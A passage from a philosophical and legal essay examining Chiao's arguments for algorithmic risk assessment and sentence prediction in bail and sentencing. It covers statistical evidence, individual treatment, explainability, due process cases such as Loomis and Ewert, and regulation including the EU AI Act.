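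Chiao could also reply that consistent judges are easier to correct, though this is an inference from his position and he does not say it in these works. If an appeal court decides that sentences for this offence are 10 months too long and every judge complies, the five sentences with the tool become 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 months, all within four months of the right sentence of 20. Without the tool, they become 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 months, and only one is that close. This reply works only if someone knows which way to move the average and has the authority to move it. Otherwise the tool may entrench the present level, because each new sentence that follows a prediction becomes evidence for the next prediction.

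Poama (2024), in *SAILS Lunch Time Seminar*, raises a related worry about feeding sentences back into the tool. The case for trusting the typical sentence resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more likely to be right as a group grows, if its members share a goal, do better than chance and judge independently. But a judge who trusts the typical sentence has good reason to copy the tool's prediction rather than judge independently. If 100 judges think for themselves and the next 100 copy, the dataset contains 200 sentences but only 100 independent judgments. Poama examines three institutional remedies and finds none that is both feasible and desirable.

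The requirement that judges share a goal is a bigger problem for Chiao, because the 2021 article is about judges who don't. In those cases, the theorem gives no reason to think that the typical sentence is correct. The tool can still make sentences more predictable, but Chiao can't also defend it by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd.

### The demand for individual treatment

Other critics would object even if the typical sentence were right. They say that a court must judge the person in front of it and that a tool can only sort people into types. In 2019 Chiao distinguished three things this objection might mean.

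On the strongest reading of the demand for individual treatment, courts need not treat like cases alike. Taken literally, this would also be an objection to judges, since they have to apply general rules. A more moderate version says that several different sentences may be acceptable for the same crime. Chiao agrees, but a tool can recommend a range of sentences, and many sentences can still be wrong even when more than one is acceptable.

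On the second reading, courts should treat like cases alike, but no two cases are alike in every relevant way. Chiao replies that legal decisions often depend only on whether someone passes a threshold. One defendant may be likely to miss court because of a drug problem and another because of homelessness, yet both may be too risky to release.

The last reading is that cases can be alike, but tools miss some of the facts that matter. Chiao takes this seriously as a claim about particular tools. It is clearly true of mandatory minimum sentences, which are very crude algorithms, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that every algorithm must be crude. Sixteen pixels can't show the Mona Lisa, but a digital photograph, which has many more, can. The comparative test is the way to find out whether a particular tool misses more than the officials it would guide.

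Chiao also argues that insisting too strongly that each offender is unique makes bias impossible to detect. If no two offenders are comparable, no Black offender is comparable with a white one, and nobody can show that a court treated either unfairly. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a prisoner on Georgia's death row presented statistics suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The Supreme Court assumed the figures were sound but ruled against him, five votes to four, because they didn't show that any official had discriminated in his case. Requiring individual proof can therefore protect the state as well as defendants.

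### The prison yard

In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) argues that algorithms would still make us uneasy even if they became fair and transparent, because of the intuition that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you. He responds with the modest principle that we always have a reason to want accurate verdicts. Other values may outweigh that reason, but they can't cancel it. So if an algorithm makes verdicts more accurate, we always have some reason to use it.

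Philosophers usually test the intuition on invented cases about statistical evidence, which is evidence of how often something is true of a group, used to decide whether it is true of one member. In the best-known case, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine of them attack a guard and one refuses to take part, but nothing shows which one. The state prosecutes Jones, one of the 100. He is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, which is probably a higher probability than in many trials that end in conviction, yet most people are reluctant to convict him.

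Chiao first argues that statistical and individual evidence are less distinct than they look. A court believes an eyewitness who identifies Jones because people in general are fairly good at recognising faces, even though the testimony seems to be about Jones himself. Courts also accept some openly statistical evidence, such as matches from a DNA database. At a bail hearing, the disputed question is itself about probability, because the prosecution has to show only that a defendant poses an elevated risk of absconding. So even someone who would acquit Jones has little reason to object to statistics at bail, where courts use risk assessment tools most.

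Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) offer a more exact account of what is wrong with convicting Jones. They call a belief sensitive if we would probably not have held it had it been false. If Jones had not joined the attack, an eyewitness would probably not have named him, but the fact that nearly everyone in the yard took part would still have been evidence against him.

Chiao replies that tracking the truth can also mean getting it right across many cases, which is how doctors assess a medical test. They measure its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. In the yard example, the rule "convict everyone who was there" catches all 99 attackers, so its sensitivity is 1. The only innocent person was also in the yard, so the rule clears no one and its specificity is 0.

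Now suppose that the police had originally also suspected the 9,900 residents of a nearby town, all of them innocent. There are now 10,000 suspects, of whom 99 are guilty. The same rule still convicts all 99 and one innocent person, but it also clears the 9,900 residents. Its specificity is 9,900 divided by 9,901, or about 0.9999, so on this description the rule is almost perfect. Chiao gives the specificity as 0.99, which understates his point.

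The extension shows that presence in the yard can be very informative evidence, but it doesn't make the case against Jones any stronger. In both versions the rule convicts 100 people, one of them innocent, so the chance that Jones is that person is still 1 in 100. Chiao accepts that ruling out people who were never really suspects cannot make a rule acceptable. He thinks the decision to convict depends on how bad each kind of error is. Convicting all 100 prisoners punishes one innocent person, while acquitting them all frees 99 guilty ones. Someone should therefore convict if they think a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but not if they think it is 200 times as bad.

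### Incentives, luck and the rule of law

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher would keep statistical evidence out of trials because of its effect on incentives, not because they think a court must know that a defendant is guilty. If a court will convict every prisoner who was in the yard during an attack, a prisoner there gains nothing by staying out of it. Chiao answers that the size of this effect will vary, since many people know nothing about the law of evidence and most refrain from assault for reasons other than fear of conviction. He adds that bad incentives may outweigh the value of an accurate verdict but do not remove that value.

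The point about incentives may be more serious for risk assessment tools than Chiao allows, because some of these tools score people on facts they cannot change. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) defends a right to individual treatment that allows statistical prediction, but only from factors that people can anticipate and deliberately avoid. The state must also distribute any unavoidable burdens fairly, or outweigh them with benefits to the same people. These conditions would exclude the most common uses of algorithms in bail and street crime, though perhaps not in white-collar crime. They would also bar judges from holding a defendant's youth or poverty against him. It is easier to remove a factor from a tool than to make a judge ignore it, so Jorgensen's view could favour a carefully restricted tool over unaided discretion.

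The philosopher Georgi Gardiner (2018) argues that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if all it can say afterwards is "you win some you lose some", and that a mistaken conviction should result from something abnormal, such as a witness who lied. Chiao finds this mysterious, since an innocent person who spends years in prison is wronged just as much when the evidence came from an eyewitness. He seems right about the harm, but a defendant can challenge an eyewitness by showing that the light was poor or that the witness held a grudge. Anything Jones could say about the figure of 99 in 100, every other prisoner could say too. Gardiner's complaint is more persuasive if it is about what a defendant can do at trial rather than about luck.

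The worry also has a constitutional version. Courts are supposed to check that the government has lawful authority each time it uses force against someone, but a court that convicts Jones on the statistics has checked only that the government would be entitled to punish nearly everyone in his position. Chiao replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they can do only by choosing some features of a case to compare and ignoring the rest. He adds that courts may not be the only institution able to prevent arbitrary power. If speed cameras became reliable enough, their accuracy could protect drivers better than the chance to argue with a police officer in front of a judge.

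The appeal to like cases is much stronger for sentencing than for guilt. When a judge compares Jones with other people convicted of attacking guards, the court has already established what he did and is deciding his sentence, whereas in the prison yard example the comparison is supposed to establish what he did. Chiao's example of *United States v. Shonubi* shows how easily these two uses are confused. The trial judge had to sentence a heroin courier partly on the amount he had smuggled on earlier trips, and estimated it from the amounts that other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same airport. Chiao thinks the judge was simply deciding which features of the case mattered, as judges ordinarily do. The appeal court rejected the estimate and, as Jorgensen reports, demanded evidence pointing specifically to conduct for which the defendant was responsible. A sentence predictor would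 pass that test if the facts a judge entered were properly proved, because it would use other cases only to suggest the sentence.

Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that this debate has focused too much on whether decisions conform to the law and too little on how courts reach them. On that view, using a more accurate tool might still be a loss if nobody had to answer to the defendant for the result. But Tasioulas doesn't conclude that tools could never properly replace judges.

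### Culpability and moral uncertainty

Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, returns to the intuition that Chiao tried to weaken. Modern criminal law bases guilt on what a particular person intended, knew or believed. Ravid argues that risk assessment tools turn that person into a "predicted object", and that they are changing criminal law itself because courts, police and prisons now use them from first suspicion to early release. In Villanova University's interview with him, *Risk Assessment Algorithms Remove the Individual from the Criminal Process*, he accepts that a well-made tool might predict very accurately, but says that there is always an outlier and "I, the individual, want to be that outlier". He proposes a right to contest the prediction and to be heard.

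Ravid describes a woman who said she hadn't known about the drugs that border officers found in her car. An expert testified that people in her situation usually do know. Ravid suspects that courts are becoming more receptive to such reasoning because algorithms have accustomed them to it. Yet this prediction came from a human witness, which fits Chiao's view that courts have always relied on generalisations about groups. The example is still troubling because the testimony bore on her guilt. Ravid's objection is strongest when a court is deciding guilt, and much weaker at a bail hearing, where the court is not deciding what anyone deserves.

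*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) is more awkward for Chiao because it criticises both sides. Hercules is Ronald Dworkin's imaginary perfect judge. Cox doubts one of the main arguments for human judges, that they can explain their decisions, but also doubts the argument that people are entitled only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. That argument depends on our knowing what "better" means, and often we don't, even when we know all the facts and have no political disagreement to resolve.

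Suppose a judge is 60 per cent confident that a burglar deserves 24 months and that 12 would be slightly too lenient, but sees a 40 per cent chance that anything over 12 months would be a grave injustice. A machine built to follow the more likely view would give 24 months. A careful judge might well give 12, because wrongly giving 12 would be a much smaller mistake than wrongly giving 24. Cox argues that fixing a machine's objective in advance usually rules out this kind of caution.

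The criticism applies only partly to Chiao's sentence predictor, because it is designed to match what judges do, and its data would include sentences that judges had shortened because of such doubts. But it would recommend the typical response to uncertainty even to a judge with greater doubts than usual. That judge could still depart from the prediction. If most judges stopped thinking independently, as Poama fears, later predictions would be based on data that reflected fewer of those doubts.

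## Accountability, explanation and democratic oversight

Someone jailed partly because of an algorithm's score might want to challenge the score, hear an explanation of it, or have a say as a citizen in whether courts use the tool. Critics often call all three "accountability", but a court can provide one without the others. For example, a defendant may have no way to appeal a score even if all the tool's weights are public. Chiao thinks defendants have only a limited right to challenge tools, and he doubts that judges' explanations of their decisions are much better than those available for a tool's scores. He looks mainly to public regulation to keep tools reliable.

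### Challenging a score

Chiao asks what due process, the procedural rights owed to a person whose liberty is at stake, already gives a defendant at an ordinary Canadian bail hearing. If the police file lists someone else's conviction, the defendant can point out the mistake. But the law lets judges weigh the facts as they see fit, so the defendant can't object merely to the weights a judge chooses. A detained defendant can ask for a review only if the judge made a legal error, the decision was clearly inappropriate or circumstances have materially changed.

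Chiao infers that defendants would keep these rights if judges began using a tool. They could correct the facts that go into the score and dispute how the judge uses it. They would not gain a right to contest the tool's design, meaning which factors it includes and how it weights them, because they never had a right to contest how a judge reasons. He allows for exceptions, such as racial discrimination.

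The Harvard comment *State v. Loomis* describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court drew nearly the same line in 2016. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision, relying partly on a COMPAS estimate of his risk of reoffending. Loomis could check the criminal record and interview answers behind the estimate, but neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS had used them, because the developer treated the method as a trade secret.

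The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could have corrected any false information and that the judge had been free to disagree with the score. But it said scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required future reports to carry five warnings. These cover the secrecy of COMPAS's method, its reliance on group data, the lack of any study checking it on Wisconsin's population, questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and its original purpose, which was to inform decisions made after sentencing. According to the Harvard comment, the warnings will probably achieve little, since they don't tell judges how far to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS, and she criticised the court's refusal to accept a brief from the developer.

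The ruling fits Chiao's account of due process, but he should still find it troubling. If nobody had tested COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, nobody knew whether it predicted better than Wisconsin's judges, so the comparative test gave no reason to use it. Chiao says it would be disappointing if tools were merely no worse than judges.

His distinction between facts and design also leaves out the calculation. Suppose a tool should add two points for each court date a defendant missed, but a programming error makes it add two for each date the court scheduled. The score is wrong even though the facts and the design are sound, and a defendant who can't see the calculation can't find the error. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) contrasts Loomis's case with one in which an American court found that teachers must be able to check the scores an algorithm gave them. A 2019 Idaho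 statute similarly lets defendants review all the calculations and data behind their own scores from pretrial tools, and developers can't use trade secrecy to stop them. Chiao could accept this rule, because it only extends the right to correct mistakes.

The analogy between a tool and a judge is weakest on scale. Suppose a province has 40 bail judges who each hear 500 cases a year, and one of them needlessly detains 10 people a year by giving too much weight to homelessness. A tool with the same flaw would needlessly detain 400 a year if every judge followed it. A defendant who gets a bad judge may get a better one next time, but would face the same tool at every hearing. A right to challenge the tool's design would therefore protect far more people than a right to challenge one judge's habits. But 400 similar mistakes are also easier to spot in the records than 10, and correcting the tool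 once would stop them all.

Chiao thinks a specialised regulator would find such flaws more reliably than defendants would. Lawyers and judges seldom have the statistical training to find them, and the flaws that came to light would depend on which cases happened to go to court instead of ending in a plea bargain. In 2023, Chiao added that many people cannot afford a lawyer to defend their rights.

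Some legal challenges have succeeded, though. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case where the defence won access to the source code of a program that interprets DNA samples. It also refers to a ruling that risk tools used on Indigenous offenders must be validated for them. In that case, *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged several tools that the federal prison service used. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to keep accurate information, because it had not checked whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

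*Ewert* does not refute Chiao's reading of due process, since the court rejected the prisoner's constitutional claims and the statute does not govern bail. But the responsible agency had left the problem alone for years, and a prisoner had to sue to get it addressed. A regulator may be better than a court at testing a tool, but it could overlook a problem that a defendant has a strong reason to look for.

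Huq offers a way to keep some individual challenges. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers arguments for such a right from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, from the quality of the state's reasoning, and from harm to third parties, and concludes that none supports a general right. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, enforceable in court, would usually be preferable. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent risk of missing court do miss it. Huq thus agrees with Chiao that the state does not owe people a human decision for its own sake, but he would let defendants challenge a badly designed tool. This seems the better position, and it is compatible with having a regulator. A bail court could leave the statistics to the regulator and ask only whether the regulator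 had validated the tool for people like the defendant.

People may value human judges partly for the chance to speak to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. Defendants already have a chance to speak at a bail hearing where the judge only consults a score.

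### Explaining a decision

Chiao concludes that a tool can be acceptable even if defendants and judges don't understand it, as long as experts do. Most airline passengers can't explain how a plane stays up, and few heart patients understand their surgery. Many risk assessment tools easily meet this standard because they use fairly simple regression models. Some machine-learned models don't, since even their designers may be unable to say why a combination of facts predicts an outcome. Chiao admits that this is unsettling, but he finds it hard to say what is wrong with using such a model, apart from the risk that it is unreliable.

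Chiao's main reply is that judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones. There is some evidence that people overlook this. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who argue that human decision-makers are often as opaque as algorithms but that people wrongly believe they understand the humans better.

Chiao returned to the subject in a 2022 chapter on transparency in Ryberg and Roberts's collection *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*. He again relies on the comparative test, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*. In his own chapter in the collection, *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, Ryberg complains that critics often mention opacity but seldom say precisely what the problem is. To help identify it, he draws on the older debate about why judges should give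 reasons.

One familiar answer in that debate is that stated reasons, even insincere ones, allow an appeal court to catch mistakes. Suppose a judge jails a defendant for being insolent but writes that the defendant has missed court five times. The appeal court can still check whether that is true and whether it justifies jail. Chiao's reply therefore answers people who want to know what caused a decision, but not those who want to know whether it was justified. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, use a similar distinction to defend AI. A machine has no motives to report, but they think a legal explanation requires reasons that justify the decision, not access to anyone's motives.

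Written reasons are much worse at exposing bias than an audit of an algorithmic tool. A judge can give a respectable reason for every detention and still detain Black defendants more readily than white ones with similar records. An auditor can test a tool by changing one fact about a defendant, leaving the rest alone and checking whether the score changes, but can't run that test on a judge who has already heard the case.

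Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to moral uncertainty will often be unable to give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. If someone asked the cautious judge from the previous section why the burglar deserves only 12 months, she could not honestly answer, because she thinks he probably deserves more.

Engineers have tried to make complex models explainable, with mixed results. One common technique is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present its workings as the explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such explanations "insincere-by-design" because they are constructed after the fact. Chiao finds much the same fault in judges. Another technique is to tell the user what would have changed the result, such as one fewer missed court date. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) tested this technique on eight judges,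 using the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool. All eight mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones, and when the researchers corrected them, they ignored the explanations. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an accurate explanation can still be useless to the person making the decision.

Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Ryberg quotes a rule from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that nobody should use a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Chiao has no reason to resist that rule, but it doesn't settle what to do if the black box performs better, say by making 180 mistakes in 1,000 cases where the interpretable model makes 200. For Chiao, the 20 extra mistakes would always count against the interpretable model, though they might not be decisive. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard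 fairness in an AI age?*, a group of researchers advising the US National Institute of Justice is stricter, rejecting hidden processes for critical decisions wherever constitutional rights are at stake. The choice between accuracy and interpretability may be rare in practice, since Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes use that needs a complete black box.

The philosopher Antony Duff holds that punishment should communicate to wrongdoers what they did wrong, and an algorithm seems unable to do that. Chiao replies that bail comes before any finding of guilt, so there is no message to send yet. At sentencing, he argues, a prediction need not interfere with the message, and a sentence predictor might make it clearer by removing arbitrary differences between sentences. He is right that arbitrary differences make the message less clear. But a judge who adopts the predicted term without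 thinking about the case will have little to tell the offender about why it is deserved.

### Who controls the tools

Chiao distrusts private vendors because their tools mostly score poor people, who have little power as consumers and whom market incentives may not protect. He would prefer governments to develop the tools themselves, but he considers it more realistic to have a regulator monitor their design, use and continuing reliability. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* suggests that governments buy only open-source sentencing tools, with public code, weights and anonymised training data, even if they cost more at first. That would solve the problem of secrecy, but someone would still need to check the tools.

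Chiao leaves it to the political community, not the regulator, to decide how to weigh wrongful detentions against wrongful releases. Yet the voters who would make this decision are the same people whose emotions worry him. He complains of populist campaigns in criminal justice and hopes that technology will make criminal law "less sensitive to popular emotion".

He could reconcile these positions by letting voters set the general policy and keeping public anger out of individual cases, much as governments set an inflation target and leave interest rates to a central bank. But a tool also lets an angry public change many decisions at once, whereas under discretion many judges would have to change their minds. Suppose a tool assesses 10,000 defendants a year and recommends detention above a 30 per cent risk, which covers 1,500 people. After a notorious murder by someone on bail, the legislature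 lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, and another 1,500 people qualify. If their average risk is 25 per cent, detaining them prevents trouble from about 375 people and jails about 1,125 who would have caused none.

In Chiao's favour, legislators could see those figures before they voted, whereas nobody can forecast the effect of urging judges to be tougher so precisely. It is doubtful that the figures would restrain legislators, however, since legislatures have passed many mandatory minimum sentences whose costs were easy to foresee.

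Chiao says little about who belongs to the political community that should decide. If it includes every voter in a state, most of its members will never face a bail hearing. Okidegbe argues in *The Democratizing Potential of Algorithms?* (2022) that officials buy, design and oversee pretrial tools without involving the racially marginalised communities those tools affect most. She wants to shift power over the tools towards these communities. The kind of expert regulator Chiao proposes could leave them as excluded as before.

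Residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods often suffer more crime too, and they disagree about how much risk to accept, so Okidegbe's proposal would require someone to decide who speaks for them. She also accepts that giving residents real power may be incompatible with what supporters of the tools want.

Chiao could accept much of this. He argues for relying on experts to measure whether a tool works, not to decide how to weigh its mistakes. Residents of these communities could help set the weights while statisticians tested the results. He would find it much harder to accept a community veto over a tool that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than judges do and adds no racial skew.

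### Oversight in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious law on the subject, classifies as high-risk the AI systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law, along with some tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending. Developers of these systems must document them, manage their risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits has applied since February 2025.

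The Act covers much more than Chiao's regulator would, but it provides less scrutiny where he most wants it. Developers of court tools generally certify their own compliance, and the Act does not require a tool to outperform the judges it assists, so a compliant tool could still fail Chiao's comparative test.

Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* describes a Canadian federal directive under which a questionnaire about an automated system's likely impact determines the safeguards it needs. Daly calls the directive non-binding, and it applies to public administration, not to judges deciding bail. *Ewert* gives prisoners firmer protection, but only if someone brings a case. Neither provides the standing body of experts that Chiao has in mind.

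American rules vary by state. Idaho's statute opens pretrial tools to inspection by the public as well as defendants, but leaves the inspecting to others. California's SB 36, also from 2019, comes closer to Chiao's demand for continuing checks, because it requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish information about them. But the agencies are responsible for validating the tools they use, so the validation is less independent than a regulator's would be. In Wisconsin, the warnings from Loomis's case are still the main safeguard.

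Judges face little scrutiny of this kind. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings containing made-up quotations after relying too heavily on AI. It also reports that judges face few formal consequences for such errors. Lawyers who make the same mistake can be sanctioned.
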